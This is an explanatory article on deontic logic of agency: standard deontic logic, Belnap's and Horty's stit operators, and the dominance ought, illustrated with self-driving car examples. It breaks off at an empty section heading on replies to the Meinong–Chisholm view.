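# Deontic logic of agency for the obligations and prohibitions of autonomous systems

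## Why obligation needs a logic of its own

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It covers what follows from the claim that something must, may or must not be done, and which such claims can be true together. In a deontic logic of agency, formulas also name who has to act and distinguish what an agent brings about from what merely happens. Philosophers developed these logics for human duties. Computer scientists have since used them to state the duties of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems precisely enough for a program to check.

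Engineers who verify autonomous systems can already use temporal logic to state that a car will never hit the car ahead or will eventually reach its exit. A separate logic of obligation therefore needs to offer something temporal logic does not.

### Four statements about one car

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue for one by setting four sentences side by side:

- The car will change lanes.
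- The car can change lanes.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

"Will" expresses a prediction, which comes true even if the car hits a slippery patch and slides over the line. "Can" expresses an ability that the car may never use. "Sees to it" means that the car itself causes the change. "Ought" means that the car has a duty, which it may fail to fulfil.

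Shea-Blymyer and Abbas claim only that no two of these sentences are equivalent. They are right not to claim more, because some of the sentences do entail others. If a car sees to it that it changes lanes, then it does change lanes, a principle that virtually all accounts of agency accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Such a car evidently can change lanes as well. But none of the first three sentences entails that the car ought to change lanes, and an obligation to change lanes does not entail that it will.

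It is less clear whether "ought" implies "can". On Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's account of "ought", a car can fail to meet an obligation because it is unable to change lanes. Yet *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) points out that the traditional deontic logic of "seeing to it" implies a minimal form of "ought implies can". Philosophers have defended both weaker and stronger forms.

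### Why "ought" cannot mean "necessarily" or "always"

Alethic modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, has two main operators. The box expresses necessity: □p means that p holds in every accessible world, or every alternative that counts as open. The diamond expresses possibility, and ◇p abbreviates ¬□¬p, "it is not necessary that not p". In linear temporal logic (LTL), the best-known version for verifying machines, the accessible worlds are the moments of a single timeline from now on, so the box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually".

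Obligation needs a logic of its own because obligations can be violated, which the logic of necessity does not allow. The two concepts are similar in structure. The obligatory corresponds to the necessary, the permitted to the possible, and the forbidden to the impossible, a parallel that scholars in the Islamic world had noticed by the tenth century. But if "the car ought to stop at the stop sign" is written as □stop, it means that there is no accessible world in which the car fails to stop, as *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) explains. Alethic logic, the logic of necessity, also contains the principle □p → p (what is necessary is true). If the car's brakes fail and it rolls through the junction, □stop was therefore false all along, and on this translation the car never had a duty to stop.

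Suppose we still say that the car had a duty to stop and did not stop, or □stop ∧ ¬stop. In this logic, □stop implies stop, which contradicts ¬stop. Any sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so we could derive that the car ought to reverse and also that it ought to speed up. A designer therefore can't use this logic to work out what the car should do right after a breach, which is when the designer most wants to know.

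The same problem arises in LTL. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, observes that people can violate a norm without making the system around it inconsistent, whereas violating an ordinary logical constraint produces a contradiction. His example is a fictional privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses offenders who destroy the data before looking at them. If we translate "forbidden" as "always not", the condition "collecting is forbidden, and you are collecting" can never be true, so a rule about what to do in that case never applies. Since "permitted" means "not obligatory not to", it becomes "eventually", and permission to collect data becomes a statement that someone eventually will.

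Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that all this discredits one translation and leaves LTL itself unharmed. They take the same privacy act and write ordinary LTL formulas that sort every possible run of events into fully compliant, compliant after a remedy, or violating. Let C stand for a court order, A for collecting personal data, B for destroying them unread, and D for collecting medical data, which the act also forbids to anyone without permission to collect personal data. The violating runs are then those that satisfy

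◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))).

This means that at some moment there is no court order, and either someone collects medical data or someone collects personal data and never destroys them afterwards. Nothing here is paradoxical, and each run falls into exactly one of the three classes.

Temporal logic may well be enough to monitor a system against a fixed rulebook, which narrows what one can claim for deontic logic. But its formulas have no operator for "obligatory". A person has to read the rulebook, work out which runs violate it, and write down the result, and the labels "compliant" and "violating" are not part of the formulas. Nobody can therefore ask, within the language, whether two duties conflict or which duties a particular car has in a particular situation. Those questions need "ought" as an operator that can appear inside a formula and be used in a proof.

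### Standard deontic logic

The system that most of the field takes as its starting point is standard deontic logic. It has one basic operator, O, read "it is obligatory that", and defines the rest from it:

- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: ¬O¬p.
- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: O¬p.

Standard deontic logic adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic. The first, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), means that if an implication and its first part are both obligatory, so is its second part. The second, Op → ¬O¬p, means that obligations do not conflict, so if the car ought to stay in its lane, it cannot also be obliged not to. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Hardly anyone defends this rule on its merits, and it is included because it makes the mathematics tidy. The logic does not include the principle Op → p, so something can be obligatory without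 being true.

In the semantics of deontic logic, a duty can still hold when it is breached. Each world has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory at that world is true. Op holds if p is true in all the acceptable worlds; p is permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. The only requirement is that there be at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicts, because if Op and O¬p both held, p would have to be both true and false in that world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so a car can run the stop sign and still have been obligated to stop. Logicians call this system KD. Shea-Blymyer classes it as S5 in his survey, which cannot be right, because S5 contains the principle that what is necessary is true. Applied to obligation, that principle would mean that no duty is ever breached.

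Alan Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a cleverer way to derive obligation from necessity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Kanger's version. It adds a constant d, meaning that everyone has met every relevant normative demand, assumes that d is possible, and defines Op as □(d → p), meaning that necessarily, if everyone meets every demand, then p. A breach now causes no contradiction, because d is false in any world with a breach. With a suitably weak notion of necessity, the definition yields exactly the theorems of standard deontic logic. It works well mathematically but is less convincing as an argument that obligation is really a sort of necessity, because d contains all the normative content and can hardly be explained without talking about demands or duties again.

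Standard deontic logic does not specify who must act. If a delivery van is standing across a junction, the formula O(clear) states that the junction ought to be clear, but it does not assign the job to anyone. The obligation is met equally whether the van drives off, a tow truck drags it away, or the car behind pushes it. The designer of the van's controller mainly needs to settle whose job it is.

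### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The gap shows up in everyday speech as well. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, uses a pair of sentences of a type that goes back to Anselm. Tom has promised Bill a dance and then ignored him all evening. Bill has done nothing wrong. Now compare:

- Tom ought to dance with Bill.
- Bill ought to dance with Tom.

Most people accept the first sentence as true, but many hesitate to accept the second. Yet Tom dances with Bill in exactly those situations in which Bill dances with Tom. If "ought" only evaluated situations, the two sentences would both be true or both be false. It seems that "ought" can also assign an obligation to a particular person. Philosophers call this use the ought-to-do. They contrast it with the ought-to-be, as in "there ought not to be childhood disease", which evaluates a state of affairs without obligating anyone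 to act.

Roderick Chisholm thought the difference between the two oughts was only apparent, and so for a time did Bernard Williams, though he seems to have changed his mind later. On the view now named after Chisholm and Alexius Meinong, to say that Tom ought to do something is just to say that it ought to be the case that Tom does it. This view can handle the dance example if the logic can distinguish "Tom sees to it that they dance" from "Bill sees to it that they dance". Both camps therefore need an operator for agency, but they disagree about whether putting the old operator O in front of it is enough. The philosopher John Horty, whose logic is the one most used for machines, argues from a case about a gambler that it is not.

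### Moments, histories and paths

An agent can make a difference only where more than one future is open. A single timeline, as in LTL, cannot represent alternative futures, so logics of agency use a tree whose branches are possible futures. Saul Kripke sketched this idea in a September 1958 letter to Arthur Prior, the founder of modern temporal logic, and Prior developed it over the following decade.

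The points of the tree are moments, ordered by <, read "earlier than". No moment is earlier than itself, and if one moment is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the third. If two distinct moments both precede a third, one of them precedes the other, so the tree cannot branch towards the past. Every moment therefore has one fixed past and, usually, several possible futures. A history is a complete branch, a set of moments in a single line to which no further moment can be added, and H_m is the set of all histories that pass through the moment m. Each moment is a snapshot of the entire world at an instant, a Newtonian idea that does not fit the theory of relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) quotes three of the main developers of branching-time theory, who admit this but keep the idea as a useful approximation.

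A car is stuck behind a truck at moment m, with three histories ahead of it. On h₁ it pulls into the left lane, on h₂ it stays where it is, and on h₃ it hits ice and slides into the left lane. The sentence "The car will change lanes" is true at m if things go as in h₁ or h₃ and false if they go as in h₂. Because its truth depends on the history as well as the moment, logicians evaluate formulas at a moment together with a history through it, written m/h. The notation m/h ⊨ A means that A is true at that pair.

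The tree also clears up a small inconsistency in the literature. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first presented the four sentences about the car in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), where they called "the car will eventually change lanes" a statement about possibility. A year later they called it a statement about necessity. In a branching model, the sentence concerns one history, so it need not be either. Adding "on some path" makes it a claim about what is possible, and adding "on all paths" makes it a claim about what is bound to happen.

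They use the temporal logic CTL* for that. It combines operators for describing what happens along a single history with operators for quantifying over histories. Computer scientists call the part of a history from the present moment onward a "path."

| Formula | Reading | True at m/h when | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| XA | next | A holds at the next moment on h | X(braking): one step from now the car is braking |
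| ◇A | eventually | A holds at m or at some later moment on h | ◇(at exit): the car reaches its exit |
| □A | always | A holds at m and at every later moment on h | □(safe gap): from now on the car keeps a safe gap |
| ∀A | on all paths | A holds at m/h′ for every history h′ through m | ∀◇(stopped): however things go, the car comes to a stop |
| ∃A | on some path | A holds at m/h′ for at least one history h′ through m | ∃□(lane clear): things may go so that the lane stays clear |

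The box and diamond keep their temporal reading here, while ∀ and ∃ express necessity and possibility. The operators can be combined, as in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example ∃Xp ∧ ∀◇□p. If p stands for "the car is in the right-hand lane", the formula means that on some path the car is in that lane one step from now, and that on every path it is eventually in that lane for good.

This still does not capture "the car can change lanes". If the steering has locked, the car has no power to change lanes, but ∃◇(lane changed) is still true at m because of the ice on h₃. To express ability, the tree has to show which futures the car's own choices can guarantee, and to express duty, it also has to distinguish better choices from worse ones.

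### Where the logic came from

Georg Henrik von Wright effectively founded deontic logic as an academic discipline with a 1951 paper that treated it as a special case of modal logic, as McNamara and Prakken recount in *Introduction*. Ernst Mally had made an isolated attempt in 1926. Von Wright's first operators applied to kinds of act, but standard deontic logic instead attached its obligation operator, O, to whole propositions. Brian Chellas, who wrote a thesis on the logical form of imperatives in 1969, introduced an ancestor of the operator "sees to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the theory of that operator, abbreviated stit, from 1988 on. People saw from the outset that it could be used to reason about duties, but according to *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a thorough formal study did not come until the start of this century. Horty supplied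 much of it in a 2001 book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Agency and Deontic Logic* describes as a completely new semantics for the ought-to-do, built on the work of Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu. Shea-Blymyer surveys machine uses of deontic logic, including proposals for software agents that deduce their duties from a set of norms, for monitoring whether automata comply with norms, and for supervising a learning agent. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed Horty's logic, Dominance Act Utilitarianism, for self-driving cars and tried it on Intel's proposed driving rules. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies a probabilistic relative of that logic to agents that learn their behaviour from rewards.

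## What it means for an agent to see to it that something happens

A tree of histories shows which futures are open. Stit logics (from "sees to it that") also show which of them a particular agent can bring about, by specifying, at every moment, which histories would remain possible after each choice the agent could make. "The car sees to it that it changes lanes" then means, roughly, that the car changes lanes in every history its present choice leaves open.

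In these logics, "α sees to it that", where α is any agent, attaches to a whole sentence, as "necessarily" does. Many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, treat an action as a kind of event. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, objects that events, unlike sentences, have no negations. A logic of duty needs something it can negate and place inside a larger formula, because it has to cover what a car did not see to and what it ought to see to. Belnap also proposes that a sentence describes something α does if it means the same as "α sees to it that" followed by the sentence itself. "The car changes lanes" passes this test if the car steers over the line, but not if it slides over.

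### Choices as sets of histories

At each moment m, the agent α has a set of available actions, written Choice_α^m. Each action is the set of histories that are still possible once α has taken it. An action rarely narrows the future to one history, because what happens also depends on the weather and other drivers.

The actions available to an agent α at a moment m partition H_m, the set of all histories through m, into non-empty sets, so each history h belongs to exactly one action. This action, written Choice_α^m(h), is the one α performs at m if h is the history that occurs. An agent may have only one action, which contains every history in H_m. Belnap suspects that this is true of most of us most of the time, and he is sure that it is true when we are asleep.

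These definitions do not refer to beliefs or intentions, so the framework is easy to apply to machines. Belnap did not have machines in mind, and he set aside the computer-science literature on programs because he thought it concerned "action" only in a wide sense that includes what starter motors do. But his definitions require only a partition of histories, and an engineer can derive one from a model of a car.

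### Two constraints on choice

Two histories are undivided at m if they share a moment later than m. The first constraint is that undivided histories always belong to the same action. Suppose a car at m will reach a fork at a later moment m′, where both turns will still be open. If the car could choose the left turn at m, that choice would exclude the history in which it turns right. But that history passes through m′, where the right turn is still open, so it can't have been excluded. If the car instead commits to a turn at m by storing a route, its memory differs between the two histories just after m, so they divide at m and the constraint does not apply. The constraint implies that each later moment is compatible with only one action at m.

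The second constraint, independence of agents, requires that however we choose one available action for each agent at a given moment, at least one history belongs to all the chosen actions. Belnap calls this "Something Happens". No agent can take away another's option by choosing at the same moment. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, illustrate this with two cyclists riding towards each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep left or keep right, and all four combinations are possible, including the two in which they collide.

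Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe this constraint correctly in words, but their formula intersects the agents' whole sets of actions instead of one action from each. Jade's actions settle only her side of the road, and Kai's settle only his. The two sets therefore have no action in common, so even this ordinary example would violate the printed formula.

Independence limits how a modeller can describe actions in traffic. Suppose two cars each had an action that guaranteed it would be first into the same gap. Some history would belong to both actions, and in that history both cars would be first, which is impossible. The modeller therefore has to describe the actions as steering towards the gap, not as taking it. Independence applies only to choices made at the same moment, so a truck that parks across the lane now can still limit what a car can do next. It is still a substantial assumption,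 and it is least plausible where agents respond to each other almost instantly.

### The two operators

Let |A|_m be the set of histories h through m for which A is true at m/h. The Chellas operator, cstit, has this definition:

m/h ⊨ [α cstit: A] if and only if Choice_α^m(h) ⊆ |A|_m.

α sees to it that A if A holds in every history that α's present choice leaves open. Brian Chellas's own 1969 version required A to hold in all worlds under the agent's control or responsive to its action. Belnap complains that Chellas never explained what this relation between worlds is. Partitioning histories into actions explains it, because the relevant worlds are then the histories in the chosen action.

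The deliberative operator, dstit, adds a second condition:

m/h ⊨ [α dstit: A] if and only if Choice_α^m(h) ⊆ |A|_m and |A|_m ≠ H_m.

The added condition requires A to fail in at least one history through m, so that A was not already inevitable. Horty and Belnap studied this operator at length in *The deliberative stit* (1995), though Belnap credits Franz von Kutschera with its semantics, given in 1986. Belnap's earlier operator, the achievement stit, concerns past choices. It makes "α has seen to it that the gate is shut" true now if an earlier choice by α guaranteed that the gate would be shut by now, and the gate could otherwise have been open. This is useful for assigning blame after an accident, but cstit and dstit are more convenient for designing a controller because they apply at the moment of choice.

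### A worked example

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas draw a tree with six histories through a moment m. The agent has two actions at m, K₁ = {h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄} and K₂ = {h₅, h₆}, and a formula A is true on every history except h₄. They give A no meaning. Suppose the agent is a car behind a truck, K₁ is following closely, K₂ is dropping back, and A means that the car never hits the truck.

| History | Action | A | [α cstit: A] | [α dstit: A] |
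|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | K₁, follow closely | true | false | false |
| h₄ | K₁, follow closely | false | false | false |
| h₅, h₆ | K₂, drop back | true | true | true |

On h₁ the car never hits the truck, but it does not see to this at m, because following closely also leaves open h₄, where it hits the truck. On h₅ the car does see to it that it never hits the truck, because both histories in K₂ are free of collisions and a collision was possible, since A fails on h₄. On h₄ the car hits the truck but does not see to it that it does, because K₁ also contains three histories with no collision.

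The four histories in K₁ all continue together to a later moment m′, so the first constraint requires them to belong to the same action at m. At m′ the car has three actions, and one of them, braking at once, contains only h₂. Braking at once guarantees A, so [α cstit: A] is true at m′/h₂, although it was false at m/h₂. Both operators depend only on what the present choice guarantees, so a car that follows closely has not seen to its safety at m, even if it reliably brakes in time later.

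Now let B mean that the truck set off before the car did. This is a fact about the past, true on all six histories, so [α cstit: B] is true whatever the car does. The same goes for every logical truth, and McNamara, in *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, raises this as an objection to cstit. In contrast, [α dstit: B] is false on every history. If ∀A means, as before, that A holds on all histories through m, each operator is definable from the other:

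- [α dstit: A] is equivalent to [α cstit: A] ∧ ¬∀A.
- [α cstit: A] is equivalent to [α dstit: A] ∨ ∀A.

Dstit is clearly a better account of agency than cstit, but logicians keep cstit because its logic is simpler. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use cstit for the same reason to define what a car ought to do.

But dstit has difficulty with John Locke's example of a man who gladly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The man deliberates and decides to stay, but under dstit he does not see to it that he stays, because he could not have left. McNamara argues that deliberation may require only the belief that there are options. He adds that dstit makes agency incompatible with determinism, a view that compatibilists reject.

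A deterministic program with fixed inputs can do only one thing next. If the tree treated the car's program and everything else that affects it as given, the car would have a single action at every moment and would never see to anything in the dstit sense. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this by using the tree to show the actions open to the car. An engineer then designs the controller that chooses among them.

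### Ability and the darts player

An agent is able to see to it that A if some action available to it guarantees A, written ∃[α cstit: A]. In the example, the car has this ability at m on all six histories, including h₄, where it does not use the ability. It cannot guarantee a collision, although one may happen. Similarly, the car with locked steering might slide into the left lane on ice, but each of its actions also contains a history in which it stays in its lane, so ∃[α cstit: ◇(lane changed)] is false even though ∃◇(lane changed) is true.

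In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Anthony Kenny (1976) doubted that any logic of possibility could capture ability. His best-known counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life. Whatever happens is possible, so if "can" meant "possibly", this throw would prove that he can hit the bull's-eye. In Kenny's second counterexample, a person drawing from a shuffled pack is able to draw a red or black card, but she is not able to draw a red one, and not able to draw a black one either. By contrast, if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible.

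Stit logic handles both cases without changing the rules for possibility. The player's throw contains histories in which the dart misses, so he does not see to it that he hits the bull's-eye, even when he hits it. The draw guarantees "red or black" but does not guarantee either colour on its own.

In one sense the darts player can still hit the bull's-eye, since he just did. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that statements about ability are ambiguous. Accidental success is enough on a weak reading but not on a stronger one, which he thinks is central in normative contexts. In stit logic the weak reading is naturally written ∃A and the strong one ∃[α cstit: A], though Schwarz himself gets both by letting context restrict the possible worlds and what counts as performing the act. But ∃[α cstit: A] may be too strong. A champion also misses now and then, and if the tree contains one history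 in which this throw misses, then on this reading she is no more able to hit the bull's-eye than the beginner.

### Which inferences are valid

In this table, [A] abbreviates "α sees to it that A", in whichever of the two senses the column names.

| Principle | cstit | dstit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [A] → A | valid | valid | The history that occurs belongs to the chosen action. |
| A → [A] | invalid | invalid | A may be true by luck, as on h₁. |
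| [A] → A | valid | valid | All histories in an action share the same choice; for dstit, [A] also fails wherever A fails. |
| ([A] ∧ [B]) → [A ∧ B] | valid | valid | An action inside both sets is inside their intersection. |
| [A ∧ B] → [A] | valid | invalid | A may be inevitable. |
| ∀A → [A] | valid | invalid | The second condition of dstit excludes whatever is inevitable. |
| [A ∨ B] → ([A] ∨ [B]) | invalid | invalid | Drawing a card guarantees "red or black" but neither colour. |
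| ¬[A] → [¬[A]] | valid | invalid | If no action guarantees A, then ¬[A] is itself inevitable. |

The cstit column follows from one property of Lyon and van Berkel's models, that belonging to the same action is an equivalence relation between histories. This makes cstit an S5 operator, with the same formal behaviour as the most familiar kind of necessity.

Most of the principles that fail for dstit should fail. In an example from Belnap, someone sees to it that an injured man is bandaged. It follows that there is an injured man, but the person did not see to that, because the injury was already settled. dstit correctly blocks the inference that the person saw to it that there was an injured man, while cstit allows it. Belnap also remarks that you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, and that you did not see to this "failure" either. By the last row of the table, cstit implies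 that you did see to the failure. The difference matters for any account of refraining, which has to distinguish a car that held back from one that had no option.

Belnap also asks whether an agent that sees to it that P → Q, and sees to it that P, thereby sees to it that Q. He hints that the answer is curious but leaves it open at that point. For dstit the answer is yes, which is surprising for an operator that is not closed under logical consequence. The chosen action guarantees both P → Q and P, so it guarantees Q. Dstit also requires that P → Q fail on some history. On that history P is true and Q is false, so Q was not inevitable.

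### Influence without a guarantee

Suppose I aim a gun at you, pull the trigger, and the bullet hits you. A gust of wind could have blown it off course, but none did. McNamara points out that by either definition, I did not see to it that you were hit, because my choice left open a history in which the bullet misses. He says this "smacks of getting away with murder." Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a gust would give the same result, because the definitions don't take into account how likely each history is.

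The same problem affects the dance between Tom and Bill. The distinction between "Tom sees to it that they dance" and "Bill sees to it that they dance" was supposed to show whose duty it is. But if Bill is free to refuse, then by independence each of Tom's actions contains a history in which Bill refuses, so Tom cannot see to it that they dance. At most, he can guarantee that he asks. McNamara points out that Horty's model of a similar case avoids this problem only by making both partners unable to see to it that they don't dance.

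Nearly every outcome that matters on the road depends partly on someone or something else. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider a car whose repeated braking makes the car behind it brake too, causing a third car to hit the second. They say that the first car "facilitates" the accident and write this as [α dstit: φ], where φ is the accident. But if the third driver might react in time, the braking does not guarantee the accident, and the formula is false. The formula is true only if the braking makes the accident unavoidable, which is a much stronger condition than facilitating it.

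This creates two problems for a machine. First, a ban on seeing to it that a crash happens hardly restricts the machine. The car can follow the truck closely without violating the ban, even if h₄ is by far the most likely history. Second, if a designer instead requires the car to guarantee that there is no crash, the car may be unable to comply. In the example it can comply only by dropping back, but on a real road another driver may be able to hit it whatever it does.

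The second problem is that the car has no duty to achieve anything it can't guarantee. In Horty's logic, an agent ought to see to something only if it is able to, and Lyon and van Berkel formally prove this principle. If black ice is always possible, the car can never see to it that it stops at the junction, so it never has a duty to do so, even if it would stop 9,999 times out of 10,000.

Designers can reduce these drawbacks by choosing outcomes that the car controls more directly. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division, says that if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the following car should do the same within a fixed delay. A car with working brakes can guarantee that response, although its passengers care more about whether it stops in time. A designer can also leave remote possibilities such as brake failure out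 of the tree, but then the car is guaranteed to stop only because the designer removed the histories in which it doesn't. The remaining option is to replace the guarantee with a probability, which requires a different semantics.

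## What an agent ought to do: the dominance rule

Stit logic identifies the outcomes that an agent's choices can guarantee, but it does not rank them. For example, a car may have one choice that guarantees it stops and another that guarantees it drives on, and the tree of histories does not rank either above the other. John Horty added a ranking in a 1996 article and developed it in his 2001 book. Using a method from decision theory, he assigns a value to every possible future and rules out any action if some alternative is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. An outcome is obligatory if all the remaining actions guarantee it. The resulting logic is called Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU).

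### Comparing two actions

A value function assigns each history a number, and better histories get higher numbers. The number belongs to the history as a whole, so it stays the same from one moment to the next. It is also the same for every agent, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe it as the utility that all the agents attach to the history they share.

An agent chooses an action, however, and an action usually leaves several histories open. Horty therefore needs to compare sets of histories. If Z and Y are two such sets,

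Z ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in Z and every h′ in Y.

So Y is at least as good as Z only if the worst history in Y is at least as good as the best history in Z. Few pairs of actions would pass this test directly, because most actions can turn out well or badly depending on what other agents do. Horty applies the test separately to each background state, which is one combination of the simultaneous choices of all the other agents. State_α^m is the set of background states that α faces at m. If α takes the action K and the others choose as in S, the histories still possible are those in K ∩ S. Independence of agents ensures that there is always at least one. Horty then defines two relations between actions:

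- K ⪯ K′ if and only if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every S in State_α^m.
- K ≺ K′ if and only if K ⪯ K′ but not K′ ⪯ K.

If K ≺ K′, then K′ dominates K. Dominance is based on sure-thing reasoning: if one action is better than another whatever the other agents do, the agent can prefer it without knowing what they will do. Horty wanted a rule that works without that knowledge. According to McNamara, Horty believes that probabilities of outcomes, especially outcomes that depend on agents' choices, are often unavailable or meaningless.

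### Passing a parked van

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane of a car, α, while another car, β, approaches from the other direction. α can wait behind the van or pass it by pulling out into β's lane. β can yield or drive on. Each combination of choices leaves one history, and if α pulls out while β drives on, they collide. Waiting is worth 5 if β yields, because α can then go a moment later, and 4 if β drives on. The value of passing depends on the road. In this table, the first number in each pair is the value if β yields and the second is the value if β drives on.

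| Situation | Wait | Pass | Dominant action | α's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road ahead | 5, 4 | 8, 0 | neither | none either way |
| Red light ahead | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | wait | not to pass |
| Cyclist beside the van | 5, 4 | 3, 0 | wait | not to pass |

On the clear road, passing is better if β yields, and waiting is better if β drives on, so neither action dominates the other. If α would have to squeeze past a cyclist, waiting is better whether β yields or drives on, so it dominates passing.

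The red light example shows why Horty compares actions state by state. Passing gains α no time here, so waiting is just as good if β yields and better if β drives on. But the worst result of waiting (4) is lower than the best result of passing (5), so comparing the two sets of results directly would not rank waiting above passing.

This result also depends on β being an agent in the model. Suppose β is instead a patch of road that may or may not be icy, and the numbers stay the same. Only other agents' choices create background states, so with α as the only agent, there is a single state containing every history. Waiting no longer dominates, because {5, 4} must be compared directly with {5, 0}. Comparing sets this way also has an odd consequence that McNamara points out: a set of histories that differ in value is not even as good as itself. {10, 0} ≤ {10, 0} would require 10 to be no greater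 than 0. Similarly, a bet that pays 11 or 1 does not dominate one that pays 10 or 0 on the same coin toss.

Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, mentions in passing that nature can be counted as an agent. This solves the problem as long as the state of the road does not depend on what α chooses. Ice and no ice then become two background states, and waiting dominates again. If an engineer leaves the weather off the list of agents, the model can omit duties without the engineer noticing.

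### Optimal actions and the dominance ought

An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it:

Optimal_α^m = {K ∈ Choice_α^m : there is no K′ ∈ Choice_α^m with K ≺ K′}.

The dominance ought then has a short definition:

m/h ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|_m for every K in Optimal_α^m.

An agent α ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. With the cyclist beside the van, waiting is the only optimal action, and it guarantees that α does not pass. So ⊙[α cstit: ¬pass] is true.

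On the clear road, both actions are optimal. One guarantees that α passes and the other that it does not, so α has no duty to pass and no duty to refrain from passing. It also has no duty to guarantee that there is no collision, although it could guarantee this by waiting. This would still be true if a collision had a value of minus a million, or if drivers like β almost never yielded.

McNamara argues that dominance is too weak for ordinary decisions. Suppose he is obligated to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. Another driver could run a red light and kill him, and in that background state he would have done better to stay at home. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, and in DAU he has no duty to keep the appointment. Other people can spoil almost anything we do, so he expects "far too few dominance oughts". He accepts that Horty may be right about an agent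 who has only a dominance model. But people usually rely on something more, even without numerical probabilities, and McNamara thinks we do not yet know what it is.

The objection is serious for a self-driving car because its designers need to answer questions such as whether to pull out in front of an oncoming car, and DAU does not answer that question on the clear road. Ranking actions by expected value would answer it, but only if the designers can supply the probabilities.

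### Why finitely many choices are enough

If α had no optimal action, every optimal action would trivially guarantee A, whatever A is, so α would be obligated both to pass and not to pass. This can't happen if α has only finitely many actions. We can start with any action and, whenever another action dominates the current one, move to that one. Dominance is transitive and no action dominates itself, so we never return to an earlier action. We must therefore stop eventually, and we can stop only at an optimal action.

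The transitivity of dominance depends on independence. Suppose K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S and K′ ∩ S ≤ K″ ∩ S. To conclude that K ∩ S ≤ K″ ∩ S, we need at least one history in K′ ∩ S whose value lies between the values of the histories in K ∩ S and those in K″ ∩ S. Independence guarantees that such a history exists.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal one. Suppose a car can stop at any distance greater than zero from a line, and stopping closer is always better. Whatever distance it chooses, stopping at half that distance would dominate. Horty's official definition covers such cases, and Nair notes that the simpler definition above is a theorem in finite settings. As Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) summarise the official definition in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, α ought to see to it that A if, for every action that does not guarantee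 A, there is a better action that does, and all actions better than that one also guarantee A.

The last clause prevents contradictions. Suppose α has an endless series of ever better actions that alternately guarantee A and ¬A. Every action that fails to guarantee A has a better one that guarantees it, and the same goes for ¬A. α would therefore be obligated to see to both if the last clause didn't rule out both obligations.

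The official definition gives a strange but consistent result for the car at the line. The car ought to stop within a metre of the line, within a centimetre, and within any other positive distance, but no single stop meets all these obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid such cases by assuming that every agent has finitely many actions at each moment. The assumption suits their purpose because they apply the logic to the part of the car's software that decides between options such as changing lanes and turning right. A separate motion planner carries out the decision.

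### The gambling problem

Horty developed this definition because he rejects the view of Meinong and Chisholm, on which α ought to do something if and only if it ought to be that α does it. In the most natural version of that view for a tree of histories, it ought to be that A (written OA) at a moment m if A is true on all the best histories through m. "α ought to see to it that A" then means O[α cstit: A]. McNamara notes that this analysis satisfies all the principles of standard deontic logic and implies that agents can do what they ought to do, so Horty needs a counterexample to refute it.

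His counterexample is a bet. An agent has five dollars and can either stake them on double or nothing or keep them. Only the money matters. Pigozzi and van der Torre draw the case with four histories:

| Action | History | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | h₁, the agent wins | 10 |
| Gamble | h₂, the agent loses | 0 |
| Refrain | h₃ and h₄ | 5 on each |

The best history is h₁, in which the agent gambles. So it ought to be that the agent gambles, and on the Meinong–Chisholm view the agent therefore ought to gamble. But the agent has no obligation to take the bet in this story. It cannot choose h₁ itself, only to gamble, which could also lead to h₂. Pigozzi and van der Torre attribute the mistake to confusing "ought to be", which concerns the best histories, with "ought to do", which concerns the best actions. In DAU, neither {10, 0} nor {5, 5} dominates the other, so the agent has no duty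 to gamble and no duty to refrain.

The clear road example has the same structure. The best of its four histories is the one on which α pulls out and β yields, so on the Meinong–Chisholm view α ought to pull out. A controller built on this view would always act as if other drivers would do what suited it best. Paul Bartha, who reviewed Horty's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds it "doubly strange" that the agent ought to gamble regardless of the odds. DAU also ignores the odds, but the result is less dangerous because it permits α to pull out without requiring it.

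### Replies for the rejected view

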